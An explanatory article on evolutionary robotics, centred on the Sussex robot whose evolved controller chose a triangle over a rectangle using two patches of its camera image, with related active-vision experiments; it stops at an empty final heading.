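# Unexpected Solutions from Evolutionary Search: The Robot That Saw with Two Patches of Its Camera Image

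## How evolutionary search designs a robot controller

In evolutionary search, a computer tests a population of candidate designs and builds the next population from altered copies of the ones that scored best. After enough rounds the scores usually rise a good deal, even though nobody has specified the internal structure of a good design. The standard form, the genetic algorithm, goes back to John Holland's 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*.

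Evolutionary search often produces designs that its users did not expect. In a standard example from the University of Sussex in the early 1990s, a robot evolved to approach a triangle and avoid a rectangle using two small patches of its camera image. Inman Harvey, Phil Husbands and Dave Cliff evolved the robot's controller, which turns sensor readings into motor commands, together with the size and position of the patches. The robot's body, camera and motors stayed the same throughout.

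### The cycle

Each candidate has a genotype, a string of symbols that the program copies and alters. Decoding the string gives the controller that drives the robot. The program makes a population of strings and scores each one. It then picks pairs of parents, with better strings more likely to be chosen, and adds their offspring to a new population until it is full. The new population replaces the old one, and the cycle starts again. This cycle condenses the seven steps that Husbands, Harvey and colleagues (1997) set out in *Artificial Evolution*.

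Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994), in *Seeing the Light*, used a genotype with two parts. The first was a string of bits that encoded three visual patches, small circular regions of the camera image whose average brightness goes to the controller. Three eight-bit numbers described each patch, so this part was 72 bits long. The second part varied in length and described a neural network by listing each unit followed by its outgoing links. It specified each link's target as a number of places forward or back, or from one end of the string, so any string that two parents could produce would still decode into a network that runs.

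Each controller is then tested in a trial. In the first Sussex task, the robot started in a far corner of a dark arena that had white paper on one long wall. During each trial of about 25 seconds, the computer recorded the robot's distance from the wall opposite the paper twenty times. The fitness function, the rule that turns performance into a score, added up these distances, so a robot that crossed the arena early and stayed near the paper scored high. The score included no measure of vision. Cliff, Harvey and Husbands (1993), in *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics*, had already found in simulation that vision-guided controllers evolve under scores of this kind, which reward the robot for where it ends up, however it gets there.

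Each candidate had four trials, facing a different way at the start of each, and was scored only on its worst one. The group chose this rule because of simulations described in *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics* (Harvey, Husbands and Cliff, 1992). In those simulations, scoring by the average of several runs gave a better average but some very poor runs, while scoring by the worst run brought the worst and the average much closer together. Running four trials per candidate slowed the search, however. Testing thirty candidates took up to 50 minutes of driving, and a whole generation took about an hour and a half.

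### One round of selection in numbers

The Sussex group chose parents by linear ranking. The program sorted the thirty candidates by score, and each candidate's chance of breeding depended only on its rank, falling linearly from first place to last. The group set the slope so that the best candidate was twice as likely to breed as the median one.

That determines all the other chances. The thirty chances must add up to 1, so their average is 1/30, or 3.3%. Because they fall on a straight line, the median candidate gets the average. The best candidate therefore has a 2/30, or 6.7%, chance each time the program draws a parent, and the worst has no chance.

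| Place in the order | Chance at each draw | Expected picks in 30 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1st (best) | 6.7% | 2.0 |
| 8th | 5.1% | 1.5 |
| Median | 3.3% | 1.0 |
| 23rd | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| 30th (worst) | 0% | 0 |

A factor of two compounds quickly. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, show that this version of linear ranking has the same expected result as drawing two candidates at random and keeping the better one. A place in the next population then goes to another design only when neither candidate drawn has the best design, so the fraction of the population without the best design is squared every generation. If one candidate in thirty has the best design, the rest make up 29/30 of the population at the start, about a third after five generations and about 1% after seven. At an hour and a half per generation, selection alone would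 fill almost the whole population with copies of a single design in about ten and a half hours.

These are expected values, and actual results can vary from them in a population as small as thirty. The chance that all thirty draws miss the best candidate is (14/15)^30, or about 13%. Harvey and colleagues removed this risk by copying the best candidate unchanged into the next generation.

Harvey (1992) points out in *Evolutionary Robotics and SAGA* that comparing two robots reveals only which one did better, which is at most one bit of information. How that robot did better has no effect on what happens next in the search.

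### Crossover and mutation

Selection only copies designs that already exist. New ones come from crossover, which swaps sections between two parents' strings, and from mutation, which changes single symbols at random. At Sussex, mutation changed on average one bit in the vision part of each new genotype and 1.8 bits in the network part. If the eight bits encode an ordinary binary number, flipping the last bit changes the number by 1 and barely moves a patch, while flipping the first changes it by 128 and moves the patch across half its range.

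Crossover between two controllers that do fairly well for unrelated reasons usually produces a robot that does nothing useful, because it joins part of one wiring diagram to part of another. Harvey and colleagues therefore thought crossover was likely to help only once the population had largely converged, meaning that its members were close relatives with similar strings.

Two runs from random strings had made little progress after 15 generations. The group then watched a random population, picked one robot that moved in a "vaguely interesting" way, and started again from a population of its clones. They judged by eye because the official scores were mostly noise at that stage. Two runs from the clones produced very fit robots in fewer than ten generations. Four runs prove little, as the group acknowledged, but these fit robots descended from one that people had picked, so they were not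 the work of evolution alone.

### A small recurrent neural network

Each neural network the group evolved was a set of simple units joined by one-way links. Seven units took input, three from the visual patches and four from touch sensors. Four units gave output, two for each motor, and the difference between the outputs in each pair set that motor's speed and direction. The network could also have any number of hidden units, which are units between the input and the output.

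A unit adds up the signals arriving on its excitatory links, plus a little random noise. If the total is 0 or less, its output is 0. If the total is 2 or more, its output is 1. Between 0 and 2, the output is half the total, so signals of 0.6 and 0.8 add up to 1.4 and produce an output of about 0.7.

The group called inhibitory links vetoes. When the excitatory signals into a unit add up to more than a threshold of 0.75, the unit also sends a signal down its inhibitory links, which cuts the excitatory output of every unit at the far end to zero. The unit in the example is over this threshold, so it would veto any unit its inhibitory links reach. All links had the same strength and delay, and all units had the same thresholds, so networks differed in how many units they had and which units connected to which.

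The networks were also recurrent, meaning that their links could form feedback loops. Suppose a unit with a strong, constant input excites a second unit, and the second vetoes the first. The first unit becomes active and turns on the second, which shuts it off. The second then loses its own input and turns off, so the first starts again, and the cycle repeats even though the input never changes. Cliff and colleagues report that small networks of these units can act as oscillators. Feedback loops make a network's output depend on its earlier activity as well as on noise and the present input. This makes the network more versatile, but its behaviour is much harder to work out from its diagram.

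### Why the Sussex group preferred evolution to design

Husbands and colleagues argue that people can build very complicated systems if they can divide them into "almost insulated subsystems" and work on one at a time. The group's case rested on the expectation that good robot controllers would not divide that way. Insects manage sophisticated behaviour with few nerve cells, but the dynamics of those cells are intricate. The right sensors for a robot depend on what goes on inside its controller, and vice versa. Parts of a controller also affect one another through the outside world, because when one part turns the robot, the input to all the others changes.

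Cliff and colleagues argued that the designer's task can grow with the number of possible interactions between modules, which rises much faster than the number of modules. Five modules make 10 pairs, and twenty make 190. (The 1997 paper calls this growth exponential, which would be right if modules can interact in groups of any size, but the number of pairs grows more slowly.) With evolution, the designer doesn't have to track the interactions, because the search needs only a score for the finished robot. The same reasoning led the group to evolve networks of simple units instead of programs in a high-level language, whose ready-made commands would bring a designer's preconceptions into the search.

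The Sussex group worded this argument with some care. In 1992 they wrote that robust controllers "may well" be of the kind people design badly, and in 1997 that they strongly suspected it. They also pointed to a lack of evidence that people can design such systems, which does not show that people can't. Rodney Brooks at MIT was taking a different approach, building robots by hand in layers, each connecting sensors to motors for one behaviour. Cliff and colleagues accepted that this had worked for simple behaviours and might go on working, but they had doubts about larger systems. The Sussex robots do not settle the matter, because a controller with a dozen or so active units is well below the size at which the argument would start to apply, and *Seeing the Light* reports no hand-designed controller for comparison.

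### Evolution and gradient descent

Most neural networks are now trained by a different procedure, gradient descent, which works on a single network. It uses calculus to find which way to change each adjustable number in the network to improve the score, changes all the numbers slightly, and repeats this many times. Evolution needs no derivatives because it tries random changes and keeps what scores well. That suits the Sussex robot, where no formula connects a link in the wiring to the robot's distance from a wall. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, prove that evolving a network's connection strengths by very small mutations is equivalent, on average, to gradient descent. Their proof does not cover the Sussex method, in which a single mutation could rewire the network. Both procedures adjust a system to improve its score,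 and neither requires anyone to understand how the resulting system works.

Evolutionary and gradient-based training can reach similar accuracy while changing a model's parameters very differently. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, showed that an evolutionary method can adjust all the parameters of language models with billions of them. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, then trained the same language model with each type of method, using thirty random variants at each evolutionary step. Accuracy on an arithmetic task rose from 20.5% to 75.1% with evolution and to 74.5% with gradient-based training. Evolution moved the parameters 87 times as far, and the researchers attributed much of that movement to random drift in directions with little bearing on the task.

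### Opaque systems

An opaque system is one whose performance can be observed but whose users do not know how it works. Evolution tends to produce such systems because selection acts only on performance. In 1992 Harvey and colleagues saw this as an advantage. With an evolutionary approach, they wrote, "it may not be necessary to analyse how it works", provided one can judge how good the behaviour is. One of their simulated robots evolved a network they likened to a bowl of spaghetti. They attributed this partly to a score that did not penalise unnecessary links, but they could still interpret the network in terms of the behaviour it generated.

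Opacity in this sense depends on what a person knows, so it can end, and even a small system can be opaque. Cliff and Noble (1997), in *Knowledge-based vision and simple visual machines*, discuss evolved vision systems that are simple by engineering standards, and find it difficult to identify internal representations in them, the parts of a system that stand for things in the world. A network of a dozen units is opaque to a person who has only watched the robot drive around, until that person traces which links control the robot's behavior.

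## The robot that told a triangle from a rectangle with two patches of its image

Harvey and colleagues traced the links in the controller that steered the robot to the triangle, showing almost unit by unit how it chose between the two shapes. The controller evolved after a series of easier tasks on the same equipment, and both the tasks and the equipment determined much of what evolution could find.

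### The gantry and the camera

The robot was a cylinder 15 cm across that hung from an overhead frame, or gantry. Motors moved it around the arena at up to about 20 cm per second along each axis. It had no wheels, but the controller set speeds for imaginary left and right wheels, and another computer worked out how a two-wheeled robot would respond and moved the gantry to match. The sum of the two speeds set how fast the robot went forward, and the difference set how fast it turned.

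The group built it this way for practical reasons. Their earlier robots existed only in simulation, and simulating what a light sensor picks up takes more computing as the scene gets more complicated. A free-moving robot needs recharging or a cable that can tangle, and something has to return it to the start after every trial. The gantry could run for long periods without these problems, and it tracked the robot's position, which the scoring program needed but the controller could not access. In principle, a controller from the gantry could also have run on a real wheeled robot, but the group had not tried this and thought the gantry's limitations would probably get in the way.

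One limitation was that the robot lacked rotational momentum. Its forward speed built up over about two seconds, as a heavy robot's would, but turning took effect at once because only a light mirror rotated. Robots in the random starting populations often spun jerkily on the spot, which puzzled the researchers until they traced it to this limitation. Turning on the spot became part of every successful strategy they describe. It is unclear whether the same would have happened on a robot with real wheels.

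The camera pointed straight down at a mirror tilted at 45 degrees, which gave it a horizontal view about 60 degrees wide. The mirror turned to match the robot's heading in steps of 3.75 degrees. The equipment stored an image of 64 by 64 pixels fifty times a second, with brightness on a scale from 0 (dark) to 15 (bright).

The controller received only three numbers, each from 0 to 15, one for each visual patch of the 4,096-pixel image. A computer produced each number by averaging 25 pixels scattered across the patch. A patch could be up to about 16 degrees across, with its centre up to about 22 degrees from the centre of the view.

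Those numbers were noisy, and a single pixel could vary by up to 2 points out of 15 while the robot stood still. Fluorescent lights lit the arena's dark walls and floor unevenly. Two thin bolts that held up the lower half of the robot appeared as dark bars whenever the mirror faced them. The group had screened the arena from daylight, because controllers evolved by day worked badly under artificial light at night.

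### From a white wall to a moving target

The population size and the other search settings were the same for every task. In the first task, the white paper was a band 150 cm wide and 22 cm high. A candidate scored zero if it still had not moved after a third of the trial time.

A software error made the task harder than the group intended. It had turned off the touch sensors, which the group discovered only later, so the robots had to avoid the walls by vision alone. A robot that hit a wall could not slide along it and could only move directly away. Even so, robots with the best controllers turned on the spot until the white paper came into view, drove straight to it and stopped.

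The group then replaced the white band with a target only 22 cm wide, about two-thirds of the way along the same wall and away from the starting corner. The old score no longer worked because it gave full credit for reaching any part of that wall. The new score was the negative sum of the robot's distances from the centre of the target at twenty moments, so a score closer to zero was better.

The narrow-target task started with the twelfth generation from the wide-target task. The controller that had done best on the wide target did very poorly on the narrow one, where a different member of the population did best. Within six generations, the run had produced a controller that could find the narrow target. Harvey and colleagues tested it from widely varying starting positions and orientations, with the target in other places, and with smaller targets of different shapes. It coped with all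 of these conditions, although none had played any part in its evolution.

For comparison, they ran the search on the narrow target from the beginning, starting from the same clones as the first task. High scorers emerged after fifteen generations, but they did much worse on the wider tests. Starting with an easy task may produce more general controllers, but there was only one run of each kind, and the controller from the staged run had evolved for about eighteen generations instead of fifteen. The group called the result only suggestive.

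Next they tested the controller from the staged run with a white cylinder of similar width in place of the paper target. The robot followed the cylinder as they pushed it smoothly around the arena. To learn how, they analysed the network and found that only patches 1 and 2 affected what the robot did.

When patch 1 was bright, the robot drove straight ahead, whatever the brightness of patch 2. When patch 1 was dark, the robot's movement depended on patch 2. If patch 2 was also dark, the robot turned on the spot. If patch 2 was moderately bright, the robot moved in a circle of medium radius. If patch 2 was very bright, its input unit vetoed itself, which removed the signal, so the robot turned on the spot as if patch 2 were dark.

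The robot therefore turned until patch 1 landed on something white, drove at it, and went back to turning if it lost it. The group singled out the circling movement as particularly important for following the cylinder smoothly, presumably because the robot kept moving forward while it swung back towards the target. (The turning circuit also ran partly on noise from a faulty touch input, and some of the other evolved controllers chased spots of reflected light.)

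A controller like this is no use for choosing between two white shapes, because it drives at anything white that patch 1 lands on.

### The score for choosing the triangle

For the last task, the group fixed two white paper shapes to one wall: a rectangle 21 cm wide and 29.5 cm high, and an isosceles triangle with the same height and base width, and so half the area. The robot started near the opposite wall, from four positions and orientations that favoured neither shape. The starting population was the last generation of the staged run on the narrow target.

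The fitness function was again a sum over twenty moments in the trial. At each moment, the robot earned

β(D₁ − d₁) − σ(D₂, d₂)

The part with β rewards closeness to the triangle. In it, d₁ is the robot's distance from the triangle, and D₁ is the triangle's distance from the gantry's origin, a fixed reference point. The difference D₁ − d₁ is how much closer the robot is to the triangle than the origin is. The function β leaves this difference unchanged until the robot comes within a threshold distance of the triangle, and triples it from then on.

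The group didn't publish the triangle's distance from the origin or the threshold, but suppose they are 120 cm and 30 cm. A robot 100 cm from the triangle scores 20 points per sample, and one 31 cm away scores 89. At 29 cm, tripling brings the score to 273. If this task used 25-second trials like the first one, samples were about 1.25 seconds apart, so a robot that got close early and stayed there received the tripled score many times.

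The part with σ is a penalty for going near the rectangle, with D₂ and d₂ as the corresponding distances. It is zero unless the robot is within the same threshold distance of the rectangle. Inside that zone, Husbands and colleagues give it as I − (D₂ − d₂), where I is the distance between the two shapes. Because I is more than twice the threshold, the bonus and penalty zones cannot overlap. The group's stated aim was for robots to score highly by approaching the triangle and ignoring the rectangle. Taken literally, however, the formula makes the penalty smaller as the robot gets closer to the rectangle, so it may contain a misprint.

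Like the earlier scores, this one measures only distance. The description suggests that the shapes stayed in the same places throughout evolution. If so, a controller that always headed for the same end of the wall could have scored well.

After evolution, Harvey and colleagues started the controller from many positions and orientations near the far wall and saw very similar behaviour each time. Husbands and colleagues add that this also held when the shapes were in different positions relative to each other. That counts against a preference for one end of the wall, but they do not mention whether the two shapes ever swapped places, and they give no number of trials or success rate.

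Robots that approached the triangle and not the rectangle from all four starting positions emerged after about 15 generations, or some 22 hours. Including twelve generations on the white band and at least six on the narrow target, the full line of descent took at least 33 generations, or about 50 hours. Published times vary, probably because they count different stages of the work. Husbands and colleagues give about a day, while Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, which covers a later version evolved in simulation, gives 36 hours.

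### How the controller decided when to drive

The fittest controller had ten active units. Unit 0 received the brightness of patch 1 (v1), and unit 1 received the brightness of patch 2 (v2). Unit 12 drove the left wheel forward, unit 13 drove it backward, and unit 14 drove the right wheel forward. The robot went straight when both wheels ran forward and turned when only the right one did.

| Patch 1 (v1) | Patch 2 (v2) | Movement | In the network |
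|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Turns on the spot | Units 3, 5, 6 and 11 produce the turn without visual input |
| High | Low | Turns | Unit 0 excites unit 14 |
| Medium high | Medium high | Turns | Unit 1 excites units 12 and 13, which roughly cancel out, while unit 14 is strongly active |
| High | High | Turns | Unit 0 vetoes unit 4, unit 13 vetoes itself, and only unit 14 stays active |
| Low | High | Drives straight | Units 12 and 14 are active, and a veto silences unit 13 |

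The robot therefore drives straight when patch 2 is on something white and patch 1 is not, and otherwise it turns.

The table has separate rows for medium-high and high values because the veto threshold is 0.75. If the brightness scale of 0 to 15 maps evenly onto the network's scale of 0 to 1, unit 0 starts to veto unit 4 when patch 1 reaches a brightness of 12. Below that, the robot turns because the two signals to the left wheel cancel out. Harvey and colleagues do not give the brightness at which "low" ends and "high" begins, or explain what keeps unit 12 quiet when both patches are bright.

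Judging by the numbering, units 3 to 6 are the inputs for the four touch sensors. If so, the circuit that turned the robot in the dark consisted of three touch inputs and one other unit, and vision affected the robot's search for a target only by interrupting it.

Husbands and colleagues later summarised the controller more loosely. In their 1997 version, which they describe as crude, the robot drives straight when the two patches differ and turns when they don't. This agrees with the earlier analysis except when patch 1 is bright and patch 2 is dark. The patches then differ as much as they can, but the original robot turns. A robot rebuilt from the summary would drive straight in that case, towards places the original turned away from.

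### An approach to each shape

When the robot starts out facing a bare stretch of wall, both patches are dark, with values of perhaps 2 out of 15, so it turns on the spot and its view sweeps along the wall. From a metre away, the base of the triangle is about 12 degrees wide, or roughly three steps of the mirror. At some point patch 2 lands on the white paper while patch 1 is still on the dark wall next to it, so v2 rises to perhaps 13 while v1 stays at 2. The left wheel then starts to run along with the right one, and the robot drives forward. According to Husbands and colleagues, the robot fixes on the triangle's sloping edge.

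As the robot gets closer, the triangle's base widens in its view, from 12 degrees at one metre to 24 degrees at half a metre and 39 degrees at 30 cm. White paper starts to fill patch 1 as well, so v1 rises, and the robot turns again because both patches are bright. This turn is very short because, given where the patches lie relative to the triangle's outline, it quickly takes patch 1 off the white paper while patch 2 stays on it. The robot then drives on, usually with only a slight change of course. When it reaches the triangle, it either stops or slowly turns away and loops back, depending on its angle of approach.

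The robot often starts to approach the rectangle in the same way. As it turns, it fixes on the rectangle's edge, with patch 2 on the white paper and patch 1 off it, and starts driving towards that edge. Closer in, both patches become bright and the robot turns, as it did at the triangle. But this time the turn does not quickly bring back the combination that makes the robot drive, so the robot keeps turning until it is heading for the triangle.

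The choice therefore depends on how far the robot has to turn, after both patches become bright, before patch 1 is dark and patch 2 is bright again. Harvey and colleagues attribute the short turn at the triangle to the layout of the patches and the geometry of the shape. They draw the layout but do not work out the angles, so their explanation is plausible but not fully derived.

They also published the paths the robot took from four starting points. In two, it began directly facing one of the shapes. In the other two, it began midway between the shapes, once facing the wall and once facing away. The start facing the rectangle is the hardest because the wrong shape is right in front of the robot.

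### Two patches out of three

The whole video image was never available to the robot, though later retellings often reduce the experiment to the claim that the robot could have used all of it and instead told the shapes apart using two small patches of pixels. The number two is correct, and Floreano (2005) gives it without the misleading contrast in *Evolutionary Robotics*, a set of tutorial slides, writing that the evolved controllers "used only two photoreceptors".

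The genotype had room for exactly three patches, so no mutation could add a fourth or connect a unit to the full image. The group had therefore reduced 4,096 brightness values to three before the search began, and evolution reduced those three to two. Three patches sample 75 of the 4,096 pixels (1.8%), and two sample 50 (1.2%). Even three patches of the largest possible size would cover only about a fifth of the camera's view.

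The equipment could handle up to 256 patches, but the group set a limit of three so that they could start with very simple vision and work up to more complex tasks. They also had reason to think such simple vision might be enough, because their earlier simulated robot had found its way to the centre of a circular room with just two light sensors.

| Part of the system | What the group decided | What they left to evolution |
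|---|---|---|
| Body and movement | The gantry, the mirror and the imaginary wheels | Nothing |
| Vision | Three circular patches, each reduced to one number | The size and position of each patch |
| Network | The kind of unit, the thresholds, the link strengths, and the inputs and outputs | The hidden units and all the links |
| Training | The tasks, their order and the scores | Nothing |
| Starting point | One random controller, which they picked by eye and cloned | Every change after that |

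Even the loss of the third patch may have had little to do with triangles. The controller that followed the white cylinder already used only patches 1 and 2, and the population for the triangle task came from the same staged run, so the third patch may well have been unused from the start of the new task. Robots got no credit for using fewer patches, so there is no reason to think that selection favoured those that did. An unused patch didn't lower a robot's score either, so it could stay in the genotype for many generations.

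Floreano also says in his slides that the timing of each sensor's activation was enough to tell the shapes apart. The 1994 analysis instead refers to how bright the two patches are at the same moment. The two descriptions may be compatible, because the order in which the patches cross an edge affects which combinations of brightness occur. But Harvey and colleagues did not measure the timing or test whether it would be enough by itself.

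The result is still somewhat surprising. Nobody specified that the triangle's sloping edge would be the useful part of the scene, or that the robot should compare two places in its view. The controllers from the earlier tasks had used only one patch at a time, but this one used two together. The network's links and the positions of the patches also had to suit each other, because driving when patch 2 is bright and patch 1 is dark picks out a triangle only if the patches are in suitable places. The search found a combination that worked, using a score based only on distances.

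Evolution also found this new way of using vision after trying few designs. Fifteen generations of thirty robots make at most 450 candidates, whereas the 72 bits that describe the patches have about 4.7 × 10²¹ possible settings. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the search's efficiency, because many settings are almost identical and the search started from robots that could already find a white target.

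The group hoped the experiment would demonstrate the value of evolving the patches and the network together. It showed that this can work, but they do not report a comparison run with patches in fixed positions, which they would have needed to find out whether it works better than evolving the network alone.

All of this evidence comes from a single run and the analysis of its fittest controller. Harvey and colleagues describe the experiment "very briefly", in their own words, in a peer-reviewed conference paper that is mostly about the simpler tasks. Husbands returned to the same controller in a separate 1996 paper, which therefore doesn't show whether another run would produce the same result. Another population might have evolved to use the same sloping edge, but it might equally have used all three patches or relied on the rectangle having twice as much white paper.

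## Why a moving robot can manage with so little of the image

The Sussex arena held one triangle and one rectangle, and the robot only had to tell them apart. Several features of the scene would have been enough for that, including the slope of the triangle's sides and the amount of white paper.

### What makes a cue sufficient

A part of the available input is a sufficient cue for a task if some controller that receives nothing else can succeed under all the given conditions. Whether a cue is sufficient therefore depends on what counts as success, which objects the robot may meet, and the range of distances, starting positions and lighting.

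When a system must answer from a single look, a cue fails if two situations produce the same reading but call for different answers, because any rule based on the reading has to treat them alike.

If the camera were always exactly one metre from the shape, the amount of white in view would be enough to distinguish the rectangle from the triangle, because the rectangle fills twice as much of the image. This cue fails if the distance can vary, because the area a shape fills shrinks with the square of its distance. The triangle at 71 cm fills as much of the image as the rectangle at a metre.

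Recognising triangles takes more than this. Someone who can do it will pick out a triangle that is upside down or drawn in outline, and will reject a parallelogram even if they have never seen one before. There is no agreed list of such requirements, but they all involve cases beyond the original pair of objects. With only two objects, "the triangle" and "the one that isn't the rectangle" refer to the same object, so success in the arena can't show that a robot recognises triangles.

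### What turning adds

Active vision means moving the sensor to get the information a task needs, rather than only analysing a still image. It may be very old. Nilsson (2009), in *The evolution of eyes and visually guided behaviour*, suggests that animals first compared brightness across a scene by scanning it, and only later by using many receptors side by side.

The mirror on the Sussex robot took 96 steps to complete a turn, so two patches could provide up to 192 different readings of the surroundings. The robot didn't need to store them. It drove only when patch 2 was bright and patch 1 was dark, so its behavior depended on which combinations of bright and dark came up and in what order.

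The order depends on the slope of the edges. Each side of the triangle runs 10.5 cm sideways over a height of 29.5 cm, so it leans about 20 degrees from the vertical. As the robot turns, two patches at different heights cross a sloping side at different points along the wall, whereas they would cross a vertical side at the same point.

A worked example shows how this can separate the shapes. The patch positions in it are invented, but they reproduce the behaviour that Harvey and colleagues reported. Suppose the robot is half a metre from the wall. Patch 1 crosses the shapes 20 cm above their base, patch 2 crosses them 5 cm above it, and patch 2 is 2 cm ahead in the direction of the turn. Treat each patch as a point. The triangle is 6.8 cm wide at the height of patch 1 and 17.4 cm wide at the height of patch 2, while the rectangle is 21 cm wide at both. If the robot kept turning, its patches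 would give these readings:

| Part of the sweep | Triangle | Rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| First side | Only patch 2 is bright, for 7.3 cm (drive) | Only patch 2 is bright, for 2 cm (drive) |
| Middle | Both are bright, for 6.8 cm (turn) | Both are bright, for 19 cm (turn) |
| Last side | Only patch 2 is bright, for 3.3 cm (drive) | Only patch 1 is bright, for 2 cm (turn) |

The first side of either shape can start the robot driving. The last side makes the difference. The triangle's last side slopes back towards its tip, so the higher patch runs off the paper first, and the robot drives again after a short turn. At the rectangle, patch 2 runs off first because it is ahead, and the robot goes on turning until it finds something else. (The real widths would differ, because each patch averages over a disc and one step of the mirror covers 3.3 cm of wall at this distance.)

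A single look through the two patches can't reliably distinguish the shapes, because the first side of each can produce the same pair of readings. The patches are still enough for a moving robot, because acting on an ambiguous reading changes the readings that follow. When the robot heads for the rectangle, those later readings turn it away before it arrives.

### Moving retinas that search an image

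The Sussex shapes hung at one height, and their size in the image changed only with the robot's distance. *An Evolutionary Active-Vision System* (Kato and Floreano, 2001) gave a moving eye a harder version of the problem. Each image measured 320 by 240 pixels and contained a black triangle or square, 20 to 100 pixels high, at a random place. The triangle's base was always twice its height, so it had the same area as a square of equal height, and area was useless as a cue. The researchers also inverted about one pixel in 200 to add noise.

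The eye was a square retina of nine cells, each 5, 10 or 20 pixels wide. The cells fed into six output units, with no hidden units in between. Two outputs gave the answer, two moved the retina, one set the cell size, and one determined whether a cell averaged its pixels or read just one of them. Evolution set the 102 connection strengths and thresholds.

Every candidate saw 20 images and made 50 moves on each. Its score was the share of moves on which its current answer was right, so a candidate that always answered "square" scored 50%. In five runs of 150 generations of 100 candidates each, the best reached about 80%. A perfect score was impossible because the retina had to answer before it had found the shape. When Floreano's laboratory later counted only the final answer on each image, the best candidates could get every shape right.

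The evolved retinas started with a fixed classification, moved to the shape and slid back and forth along one of its sides. They classified the shape as a square if the side was vertical and as a triangle otherwise. Some checked a corner instead. Both methods resemble how the two Sussex patches used the triangle's sloping side, although the retinas moved in jumps across a still image.

After one coarse overview of most of the image at the start, the retina covered less than 5% of it at a time, even at its largest normal size. Over 50 moves, however, it could have covered the whole image more than twice. The network therefore had less to process at once but needed more time.

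To find out how much the movement mattered, Kato and Floreano trained networks that could not move. They divided the whole image into 192 cells of 20 by 20 pixels and trained the networks by gradient descent on as many images as the evolving retinas had seen. They trained networks with 0, 5, 10 and 15 hidden units, five times each, and none did better than chance.

That result is less impressive than it sounds. Kato and Floreano acknowledge that a different network might learn the task without moving, and one almost certainly would. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, which suits it to shapes that can appear anywhere. The experiment does show that movement let a very simple network do the task. A cell 20 pixels wide blurs the side of a small triangle, but the moving retina, unlike a fixed grid, could shift to a place where the slope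 showed up better.

Floreano's laboratory later used 25-cell retinas for two other tasks. In the first, controllers drove a simulated car on Alpine roads, and the best ones matched or beat trained human drivers. Some of these kept the edge of the road at the same place on the retina and steered according to where the retina had to point to keep it there. In the second, controllers had to move a real wheeled robot around a small arena without hitting the walls. They pointed the camera down at the line where the dark floor met the white wall. Some kept the camera moving, but from about the twelfth generation the population settled on holding it still relative to the robot's body. This worked equally well because the robot's own movement kept the line in view.

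### Staying near a cylinder without identifying it

Unlike Kato and Floreano's retinas, which had to give an answer, a robot that only has to end up in the right place may not need to give one. Nolfi's *Evolving Emergent Behaviours* describes an experiment with a Khepera, a wheeled robot about 5.5 cm across. The robot had to find and stay close to a cylinder in a walled arena, using infrared sensors that respond to nearby surfaces.

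The robot's readings near a wall overlap a good deal with its readings near the cylinder. Where the two objects give the same readings, a network that has to identify the object from a single set of readings must give the same answer for both, so it will get one of them wrong however much it is trained.

The evolved robots avoided the problem by never classifying the objects. In every replication, they moved away from walls but rocked back and forth or from side to side near the cylinder. Nolfi reports that a network connecting the sensors directly to the two wheels is enough to produce this behaviour. The robot goes forward when it senses nothing, turns away from a surface on its left or right, and backs off from a surface straight ahead. These reactions move it away from walls. Near the cylinder, going forward changes the readings so that the robot backs off, then comes forward again.

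Nolfi calls this loop a behavioural attractor, a cycle of movements that keeps the robot in the same place. It depends on details such as how sharply the robot turns for a given reading, so a designer who knew only the list of reactions would still have to work out how strong each one should be. It also depends on the objects. The list of reactions alone does not determine whether a thick rounded pillar would hold the robot as the cylinder did or repel it as a wall did.

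### When a few light sensors are not enough

The Sussex experiment allowed at most three patches, so it couldn't show how much vision would evolve if more were available. In *What if eye...?*, Tiwary, Young and colleagues (2025) ran simulations in which the number of light receptors could grow. Every population started from agents with one eye and one receptor. Evolution changed the eyes, and each new agent then learned its behaviour from scratch by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to earn more reward.

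The researchers compared two tasks, running five trials of each with different random seeds. In the navigation task, agents had to get through a maze quickly without hitting the walls. In the detection task, they had to choose the right one of three spheres that differed only in how their fine surface pattern was rotated.

| | Navigation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Typical eyes after 50 generations | Seven, spread around the body | Two, facing forward |
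| Receptors per eye | 4 | 225 |
| Receptors in total | 28 | 450 |

Detection led to sixteen times as many receptors as navigation, even though agents could move in both tasks. The patterned spheres are part of the reason, because a large patch averages a fine pattern's light and dark parts, and the average is much the same however the pattern is rotated. From a distance, an agent with only a few large patches would therefore have almost no way to tell the spheres apart. It could move closer to see the pattern better, but its time was limited, and sharper eyes let an agent choose from further away. Tiwary and colleagues also found that a larger network could not make up for eyes that were too coarse for the task.

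Two patches were enough at Sussex because the difference between the shapes was large. Two white rectangles that differed only in the direction of their fine stripes would have looked nearly identical to the same robot, however much it turned.

### Does the two-patch robot recognise triangles?

Suppose other white shapes replaced the triangle. We can infer what the robot should do from its mechanism and the invented patch positions in the earlier example, though no one at Sussex reported these inferences as results.

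The robot should also drive to a parallelogram as wide and as tall as the rectangle, with both sides leaning the same way as the triangle's last side. As the robot turns, only patch 1 is bright for 3.3 cm, then both patches for 17.7 cm, and then only patch 2 for 3.3 cm. The triangle produces exactly the same last stage. If a triangle hung next to the parallelogram, the robot would probably go to whichever it came across first.

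The mirror image of that parallelogram should have a different effect. At first only patch 2 is bright, for 7.3 cm, so the robot sets off. Once both patches are bright, it starts turning, and patch 2 leaves the paper first. The robot should then give up on this shape, as it does on the rectangle. A robot that recognised parallelograms, or rejected them for not being triangles, should treat both the same way.

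A tilted strip of paper 5 cm wide should also work as a target if it leans like the triangle's last side. Both patches are on it for only 1.7 cm before patch 2 is the only one still on the paper. An upside-down triangle should fail because it is widest at the top. Whenever patch 2 is on the paper, patch 1 is too, so the robot never gets the signal to drive.

Other patch positions would change these widths and might change some of the predictions. But two brightness values don't show how many sides a shape has or whether it comes to a point. The robot could tell this triangle from this rectangle from many starting positions. That ability is real, and it is what the robot's score rewarded, but calling it triangle recognition would be misleading.

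### The argument over representations

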